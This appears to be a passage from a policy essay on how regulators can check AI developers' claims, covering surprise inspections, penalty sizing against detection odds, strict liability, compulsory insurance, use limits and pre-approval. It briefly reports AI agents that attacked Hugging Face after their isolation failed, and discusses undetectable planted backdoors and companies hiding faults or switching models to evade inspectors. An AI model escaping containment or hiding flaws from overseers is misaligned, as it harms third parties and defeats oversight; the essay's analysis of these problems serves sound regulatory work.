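Inspectors who arrive unannounced give a company less time to hide a problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually visits American drug factories without warning, but has often told foreign ones weeks in advance. In May 2025 it announced more surprise visits abroad. It said its inspectors found serious deficiencies at foreign plants more than twice as often as at American ones, even with the warning. That figure doesn't measure the effect of surprise, because the foreign plants may have been worse to begin with, but it suggests that the FDA was lenient in giving them notice.

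Software can be much easier to hide than a polluting factory. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that when tax investigators arrived at Uber's Montreal office in May 2015, staff alerted the head office in San Francisco, which remotely logged off the Montreal computers. It said Uber had used this system, which some employees called Ripley, at least two dozen times in various countries. Uber replied that companies commonly lock devices remotely for security and that it cooperated with lawful investigations.

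An AI company could quickly redirect traffic from one model to another, so inspectors would need to preserve evidence before asking questions, by copying logs and hashing the weights on the machines in use. The European product rules that allow purchases under a cover identity also allow unannounced inspections, so some authorities already have this power. But a surprise visit is a poor way to catch an occasional fault, which may not occur while the inspectors are there.

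### How large a penalty has to be

All these measures raise the chance of catching a false claim, and that chance determines how large the penalty must be to deter one. Suppose a company gains $20 million by hiding a fault and has a 10% chance of getting caught, which is about the chance that 20 canary queries would catch a company that altered two answers in 400. The expected penalty is then 10% of the fine, so it exceeds the company's gain only if the fine is more than $200 million.

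The calculation assumes that the company keeps its gain even when the regulator catches it. If it also has to give back the $20 million, the fine needs to exceed only $180 million. Repeated checks lower the required fine more. With an independent 10% chance of detection each year, the chance over five years is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5), and a fine above $49 million would be enough.

The table shows the lowest chance of detection at which the maximum fine would outweigh a gain of 20 million (dollars for the states, euros for the EU).

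| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter, even with certain detection |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | Cannot deter, even with certain detection |
| EU, company with €400 million turnover | €15 million | Cannot deter, even with certain detection |
| EU, company with €5 billion turnover | €150 million | 13.3% |
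| EU, company with €20 billion turnover | €600 million | 3.3% |

California could sue over several violations at once, but at a 10% chance of detection it would need more than 200 of them. The European cap rises with a company's size and can deter the largest developers if the Commission is willing to impose fines close to the maximum. Besides being fined, a company that is caught may lose customers or have to withdraw its product. Volkswagen spent far more on buying back cars and repairing damage in the United States than it paid in criminal penalties.

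The people who make a company's decisions may also have different interests from the company. A manager who hides a fault to meet a deadline may have collected a bonus and left before the regulator finds out, leaving the shareholders to pay the fine. This is an argument for sworn certification, which puts some of the penalty on the person who signed.

### Liability, insurance and harm too large to pay for

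Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. The regulator does not have to prove the company's safety claims false, and the company has to decide how much safety is worth paying for. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

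Liability depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the product. A driver hurt by faulty brakes can usually do both. A woman who never gets an interview may not know that software rejected her, in which case the company pays nothing, however strict the liability rule is.

Strict liability also deters less when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If a safeguard that removes the risk costs $300 million, it is worth buying for the public's sake, but the company would spend $200 million more than it expects to save. Raising the penalty to $1 trillion would not change this, because the company would still have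 only $10 billion. Even a company that could pay in full could not bring back people who have died.

Compulsory insurance can partly make up for a regulator's inability to verify a claim. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of American nuclear reactors must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every reactor owner contributes to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together cover about $16 billion. Owners therefore have a financial interest in each other's safety, and insurers have a reason to inspect the plants.

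But the act also limits the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide how to pay for anything above the limit. Insurers of AI would also face the regulator's problem. If nobody can test for a planted flaw, an insurer cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and may charge both the same premium or refuse to cover either. A regulator could still require cover and treat the lack of a willing insurer as a warning, but cautious insurers could then keep useful products off the market as well as dangerous ones.

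### Limiting the use instead of checking the claim

A regulator that cannot establish how reliable a system is can limit the harm if it fails, then relax the limit as evidence accumulates. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case one engine stopped. In 1985, after jet engines had built up a good record, the FAA began to allow some airlines to fly up to 120 minutes away, without requiring them to prove that an engine would never fail.

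A regulator could treat hiring software the same way. It might allow an employer to use an unverified tool to find extra candidates to interview, but not to reject anyone. A hidden bias would still give some people fewer of the extra interviews, but the tool could not remove an applicant whom a recruiter would have chosen.

The regulator then has to check that the company respects the limit. Outsiders can see where an aircraft flies, but not how a recruiter uses a score or whether a laboratory's model can reach the internet. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the isolation failed. A limit is also hard to impose on a model whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot take the copies back.

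### Making the provider prove its claim

The strictest response is to refuse permission until the company proves its claim. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. While the application was pending, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. Congress then ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

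When a company has to prove its claim, it gains nothing by withholding evidence and has a reason to invest in verification. If a developer had to show which weights it serves before it could sell its model, it would probably build cryptographic commitments into its service much sooner.

Requiring proof before approval delays useful products along with harmful ones, and patients may suffer while they wait for a good drug. It also fails if the regulator accepts poor proof. Volkswagen and Boeing both needed approval before selling their products, and both got it with misleading evidence. A rule can also demand proof that no company could provide. If regulators required proof that a model contained no undetectable backdoor, they would in effect ban every model to which the cryptographers' results apply. They would do better to ask for something a company can prove, such as who had access to the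 training run and where its random numbers came from.

Permission to sell also comes too late for risks that arise inside the laboratory. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### When to accept an unverified claim

No regulator can demand proof of everything. It can arguably trust the provider when the stakes are low, the harm is reversible, some independent evidence could expose a false claim, and the penalty for lying is large enough. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries could meet all four conditions. A wrong answer costs a customer a few dollars, the shop can refund them, and complaints would reveal a pattern. Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost $300,000, probably more than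 all the harm it prevented.

The penalties are also large enough to deter small frauds. If the regulator checks one company in 20 and always detects a false claim when it checks, a fine of $1 million deters any lie that would gain the company less than $50,000. California's cap would be high enough to deter many shops, but it is far too low for a leading AI developer with $20 million at stake.

New York's hiring audits fail the same test. An applicant can miss out on a job because of a biased tool, and a later correction will not reopen a position that someone else has filled. The auditor works from the employer's or vendor's records, and applicants rarely know enough to contradict them. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

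Critics could object that such conditions entrench weak oversight. The company often supplies the evidence that the stakes are low, as when a New York employer decides that its software has too little influence to need an audit. An agency that rarely verifies anything may also lose the staff who know how to do it. The FAA, for example, had too few of its own staff to notice what Boeing had left out. And if regulators keep accepting companies' word, companies have little reason to build systems that outsiders can verify.

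Volkswagen's years of undetected cheating support the critics' point that a cross-check protects people only if someone carries it out.

But requiring verification of every claim could also weaken oversight. If the AI Office's small evaluation unit had to examine every minor update, it would have less time for the models that could cause a catastrophe, and it might end up just approving paperwork. The FAA's handling of the 737 MAX also shows that an agency can take back some of the work it delegated, which helps its own inspectors keep their skills.

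The critics' objections are therefore mainly reasons to change how a regulator applies the four conditions. The regulator should judge the stakes itself, run some of the cross-checks at random, and let its acceptance expire after a fixed period so that the company must reapply. A delivery chatbot would still pass easily. An unreleased model that might help someone make a biological weapon would fail even with those changes, because the deaths would be irreversible, no customer could provide independent evidence, and no fine would cover the damage.
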